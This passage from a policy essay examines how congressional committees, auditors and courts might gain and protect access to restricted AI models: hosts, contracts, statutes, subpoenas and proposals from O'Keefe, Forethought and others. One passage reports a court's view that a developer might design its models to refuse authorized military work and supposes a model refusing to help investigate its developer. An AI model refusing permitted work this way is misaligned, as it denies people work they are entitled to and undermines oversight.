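Rules that protect secrets well can still leave overseers dependent on the body they oversee. For example, the Defense Department decides whether House and Senate staff are eligible for clearances, according to *Adjudications*, a page from the department's security agency, DCSA. An aide hired to investigate Pentagon spending on AI weapons therefore needs the Pentagon's approval to get a clearance. If the Pentagon refuses, the aide's employer must wait a year after the final decision to request reconsideration.

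The executive branch can also stop supplying information. Lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the director of national intelligence after US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. *‘Little lily pads’* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources for both stoppages. The director's office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, but a new director later resumed the briefings. Withholding a report prevents leaks from Congress, but it also prevents Congress from questioning the report.

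Moving the computers to the overseers' own building doesn't always prevent monitoring. After the dispute over the Justice Department's record of Representative Jayapal's searches of the Epstein files, two senior House Democrats suggested bringing the department's computers to the Capitol (Fox News, *Democrats fume at Bondi after photo allegedly shows DOJ tracking Epstein database*, 2026). If the department still administered the computers, it could keep recording searches there. The Democrats also demanded a way to review the files without monitoring, which would matter more than the location. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed that tracking members' searches was inappropriate (Thomas, *House Democrats Press Bondi on Epstein Search Tracking*, 2026).

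In the lawsuits, the owners of the secrets often hosted the review, but a judge could overrule them. Apple couldn't impose its page limits, and OpenAI couldn't choose which conversations to hand over. Judges have less power over access to classified evidence, because courts generally cannot review the reasons for a clearance decision.

### Possible hosts

A developer can provide access quickly because the model already runs on its servers. The developer can also watch for stolen accounts and close them. These are good reasons to have the developer provide access when a committee is checking an agency. But when the committee is investigating the developer, the company may be able to read the committee's questions to the model.

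Giving overseers a separate copy of the model would help. In Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's ban on its products, Judge Rita Lin found that the company had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A developer can therefore supply a model without keeping access to it.

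The developer still decides how to train the model. In September 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two of the three judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design its Claude models to refuse authorized military work (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A committee might worry similarly about a model that refused to help investigate its developer.

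An executive agency may have classified networks and staff with experience testing restricted models. If a committee wanted to test a copy of a secret weapons network, the agency that runs the network might be the only one able to build a realistic copy. But O'Keefe (2026), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that separation of powers makes it unwise for Congress to depend on executive bodies for information about AI. His examples include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body that the administration reportedly told to stop publishing its assessments.

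Having an "independent" agency host a congressional committee's AI account would protect the committee less than it once did. For about ninety years, Congress could create expert agencies whose leaders the president could not freely fire. The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in June 2026, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) explains. A president who disliked the committee's questions might now be able to fire the head of the agency hosting the account.

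A chamber's security office answers to the legislature. The Senate's office already approves equipment for sending classified information, and the House's can help sweep rooms for listening devices before sensitive meetings. But in each chamber, a different official controls AI tools. The Senate's security office is under the secretary of the Senate, while the sergeant at arms approves AI tools. In the House, the sergeant at arms runs the security office and the chief administrative officer oversees AI. An aide who wanted to use Mythos on classified material might therefore need permission from two offices.

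Their main weakness is the fear of blame that Daniel Schuman described to NPR, which gives them a reason to refuse. He thought the sergeant at arms would probably respond if Senate leaders asked for faster approval. That could solve the delay, but it would also let the leaders favor the requests they liked. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this favoritism because, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval.

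The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already audits agencies for Congress. Its head is outside the executive branch's chain of command. The president appoints that person with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove them. This independence makes the GAO a good choice for testing an agency's claims. Its biggest problem would probably be building enough expertise in restricted models while continuing its other audits.

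The Congressional Research Service, another support agency, has struggled even with ordinary AI work. Over two years, it tested six models on summarizing about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*, the service's director asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers. Summarizing a bill is very different from testing a computer's defenses, and some of the models may now be out of date. Still, an agency would need specialists to tell whether a restricted model had failed or its staff had used it badly.

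A court-appointed neutral can keep each side's secrets from the other and answers to a judge. But this kind of host exists only for a court case, so a committee investigating a secret surveillance program could not use one.

### Ways to guarantee access

Any of these hosts could later stop cooperating, so an overseer would want some legal protection. The simplest option is a contract with the developer, which could guarantee a fixed number of queries, limit who can read them and require notice before the developer closes an account. But the contract would bind only the parties that signed it, and if the developer broke it, a court might award money instead of ordering the developer to restore the service.

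Overseers should also be careful about who negotiates their contracts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, reached a deal for Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches for $1 for up to a year. It told congressional and judicial offices to buy Claude through their own contracts, but on the terms GSA had negotiated (GSA, 2025).

In February 2026, GSA ended the agreement after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The dispute was between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but GSA, an executive agency, had negotiated the discount on everyone's behalf and could end it for all of them. A legislature that negotiated its own terms would be better protected from such a decision.

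A House or Senate rule binds that chamber's members, officers and staff. The Senate could order its sergeant at arms to decide on any request for an AI tool within 60 days and to explain any refusal in writing, without the agreement of the president or the House. But neither chamber's rules can force an agency to grant a clearance or Anthropic to open an account, and a later majority can change the rules.

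Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives agencies. It could bar the Pentagon from spending money on a restricted model unless the GAO got the same access. The condition would bind the Pentagon and put pressure on a developer that wanted its business, but it would have little effect on a company that didn't sell to the government. It might also last only a year unless Congress renewed it.

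Committee instructions that accompany a spending bill are weaker because they generally don't have the force of law, and a committee may have to repeat them even within its own chamber. In fiscal year 2026, for example, the House Appropriations Committee repeated an instruction to House officers to map the data that Congress uses, according to the American Governance Institute's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026).

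Congress could do more by passing a statute that requires any developer giving the executive branch early access to a model to give a congressional office the same access, and that lets the office sue if the developer refuses. The statute would bind both the agencies and the developers it covered. But the president would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. Forethought suggests putting the requirement in the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress is under pressure to pass.

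The GAO already has a statutory right to agency records and can sue to get them, but it cannot sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A similar exception in a law on access to restricted AI could exclude many of the most important uses. A right to records also doesn't include a right to run the model that produced them.

A congressional subpoena can require a developer or an official to produce documents and testify. A committee could use one to get the results of an agency's tests and question the engineer who ran them. A subpoena is less suited to getting an account on an AI system, because it normally demands evidence someone already has, not months of service. The minority party usually can't issue one on its own. If an executive official refuses to comply, the chamber can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice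 Department, part of the same executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. The chamber may have to sue instead, which can take years.

Courts can order parties to hand over evidence or permit an inspection, as the judge did with OpenAI. They can also remove an unlawful obstacle to access. In March 2026 Judge Lin paused the government's ban on Anthropic, and the GSA restored the company's products to its purchasing system (GSA 2026). In August Lin ruled that most of the government's actions had been unlawful, but she acknowledged that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (quoted in FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). The ruling protected Anthropic from illegal punishment but did not guarantee anyone access to a model. An overseer would likewise need a legal right to access before it could ask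 a court to protect that access.

### Who has proposed what

Most current proposals would help overseers check how others build, use or release AI. Fewer would have overseers use AI themselves, and they may not need a restricted model to do so.

Forethought suggests more GAO audits of AI in national security, making logs of government AI use official federal records, and letting more national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. It also suggests preparing a plan for a possible government-led AI project, with outside audits and oversight that can work despite classification. Its ideas for overseers' own use of AI, such as training, don't require restricted models. These are all brief suggestions for further work, so they leave open how a GAO auditor would get access to a classified system.

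O'Keefe's more detailed proposal would have Congress ban certain uses of AI by the executive branch unless Congress approved each one. He suggests considering the ban for criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. One of his examples is a system that combines camera footage, mortgage applications and intelligence records to find possible crimes, then recommends people for prosecution. A government could use it to look for crimes by its opponents and ignore those of its allies.

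Under O'Keefe's proposal, the president would have to send Congress a description of the AI, its safeguards, its users and its test results before using such a system. Congress could negotiate changes and then approve the system by passing an ordinary law. It could permit security updates but require another vote before the government used the system for something riskier. The proposal would exempt testing and some narrower AI tools from the ban. Employees who deliberately broke the rules and companies that helped them could face civil or criminal penalties.

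Once the ban was in place, the president would need Congress to act before deploying the AI. Normally, Congress has to pass a law to stop the president, who can veto it. The president could also veto the ban itself. If the ban became law, gridlock might block useful systems as well as dangerous ones. O'Keefe acknowledges this objection but thinks automating the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight would be worse.

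His plan is mainly for overseeing AI, though it also gives overseers some direct use of it. A new congressional office, with its own experts, cleared staff and secure computers, would study systems the executive branch wanted to deploy. Members could try prototypes there. A committee that wanted to use Mythos to investigate something else would need broader permission.

In June 2026, two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration approved a broader launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that companies could not treat the secret testing framework as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

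The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure of these decisions, let courts review them and perhaps give itself a way to override them. It warns of a hypothetical case in which, without these checks, a president secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The proposal would help overseers challenge an improper restriction, but the think tank doesn't ask for overseers to be able to use the models.

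Caputo, a law professor, wants overseers to use AI. His example is a recent change to a US air pollution limit, which required officials to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction. A judge or committee could use AI to find the assumptions behind the decision and check whether the evidence supported them. Caputo thinks existing AI tools could handle much of this work, though they would need testing first. This is a good argument for giving overseers better ordinary AI tools, but it doesn't justify giving them access to a model that can break into computers.

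### Leaks, excluded minorities and reliance on one company

Executive officials have justified restricting Congress's access to intelligence by accusing lawmakers of leaking. In June 2025, reporters obtained an early intelligence assessment that US strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The next day, the White House said it would limit what it posted on a classified network for Congress, although the FBI had only begun investigating and the White House had not established who was responsible. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that the suspicion of Congress was "unsubstantiated speculation" and that the law required agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed, according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Rage Against Trump’s Block on Intel After Massive Iran Leak*.

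An agency doesn't have to punish every reader when one legislator is suspected of a leak. With an AI model, the host could suspend that person's account while someone outside the agency investigated, and let the other users finish their work. Training could also help. In April 2026 Representative Pat Fallon introduced a resolution that would require House members and staff with classified access to complete security training in each Congress or lose that access, according to congress.wiki's *STOP Resolution* (2026).

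These answers are more convincing for specialist staff than for members. Staff go through background checks, and their employers can fire them. A member who copied working attack code would be harder to remove, and the code could do damage long before the House or the voters acted. This risk is largely unnecessary, because a member can choose the question and read the findings while a specialist uses the model.

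The majority party could also keep restricted AI for itself if committee chairs controlled accounts as they control clearances. A House Armed Services Committee rule partly avoids this problem for documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, each committee member of either party can designate one personal aide with a Top Secret clearance, and an alternate, to see the committee's classified material on a need-to-know basis.

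O'Keefe would divide his proposed office into majority and minority staffs, with some nonpartisan experts shared between them. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. For restricted AI, each party could get the same number of test hours and choose its own questions. But if specialists from both parties worked together to prevent abuse, the majority would see what the minority was investigating. A nonpartisan reviewer could check the minority's work for dangerous outputs without showing it to the chair.

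If a judge's expert relies on a single company's model, the company could change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the expert's test. The company might also have an interest in the case. In Anthropic's lawsuit, for example, it would have been unwise to use Claude to assess whether Claude was a security risk.

When one model finds no flaw, the expert could try a second company's model. If each model missed 30 percent of flaws and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss about 9 percent. The real figure would probably be higher because models trained on similar material may miss the same flaws.

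Sometimes only one company will have a model good enough for the test. The court could still use that model if the expert saved the exact version number, the prompts and the answers. But the judge should give less weight to a failed search for an attack than to a working attack.
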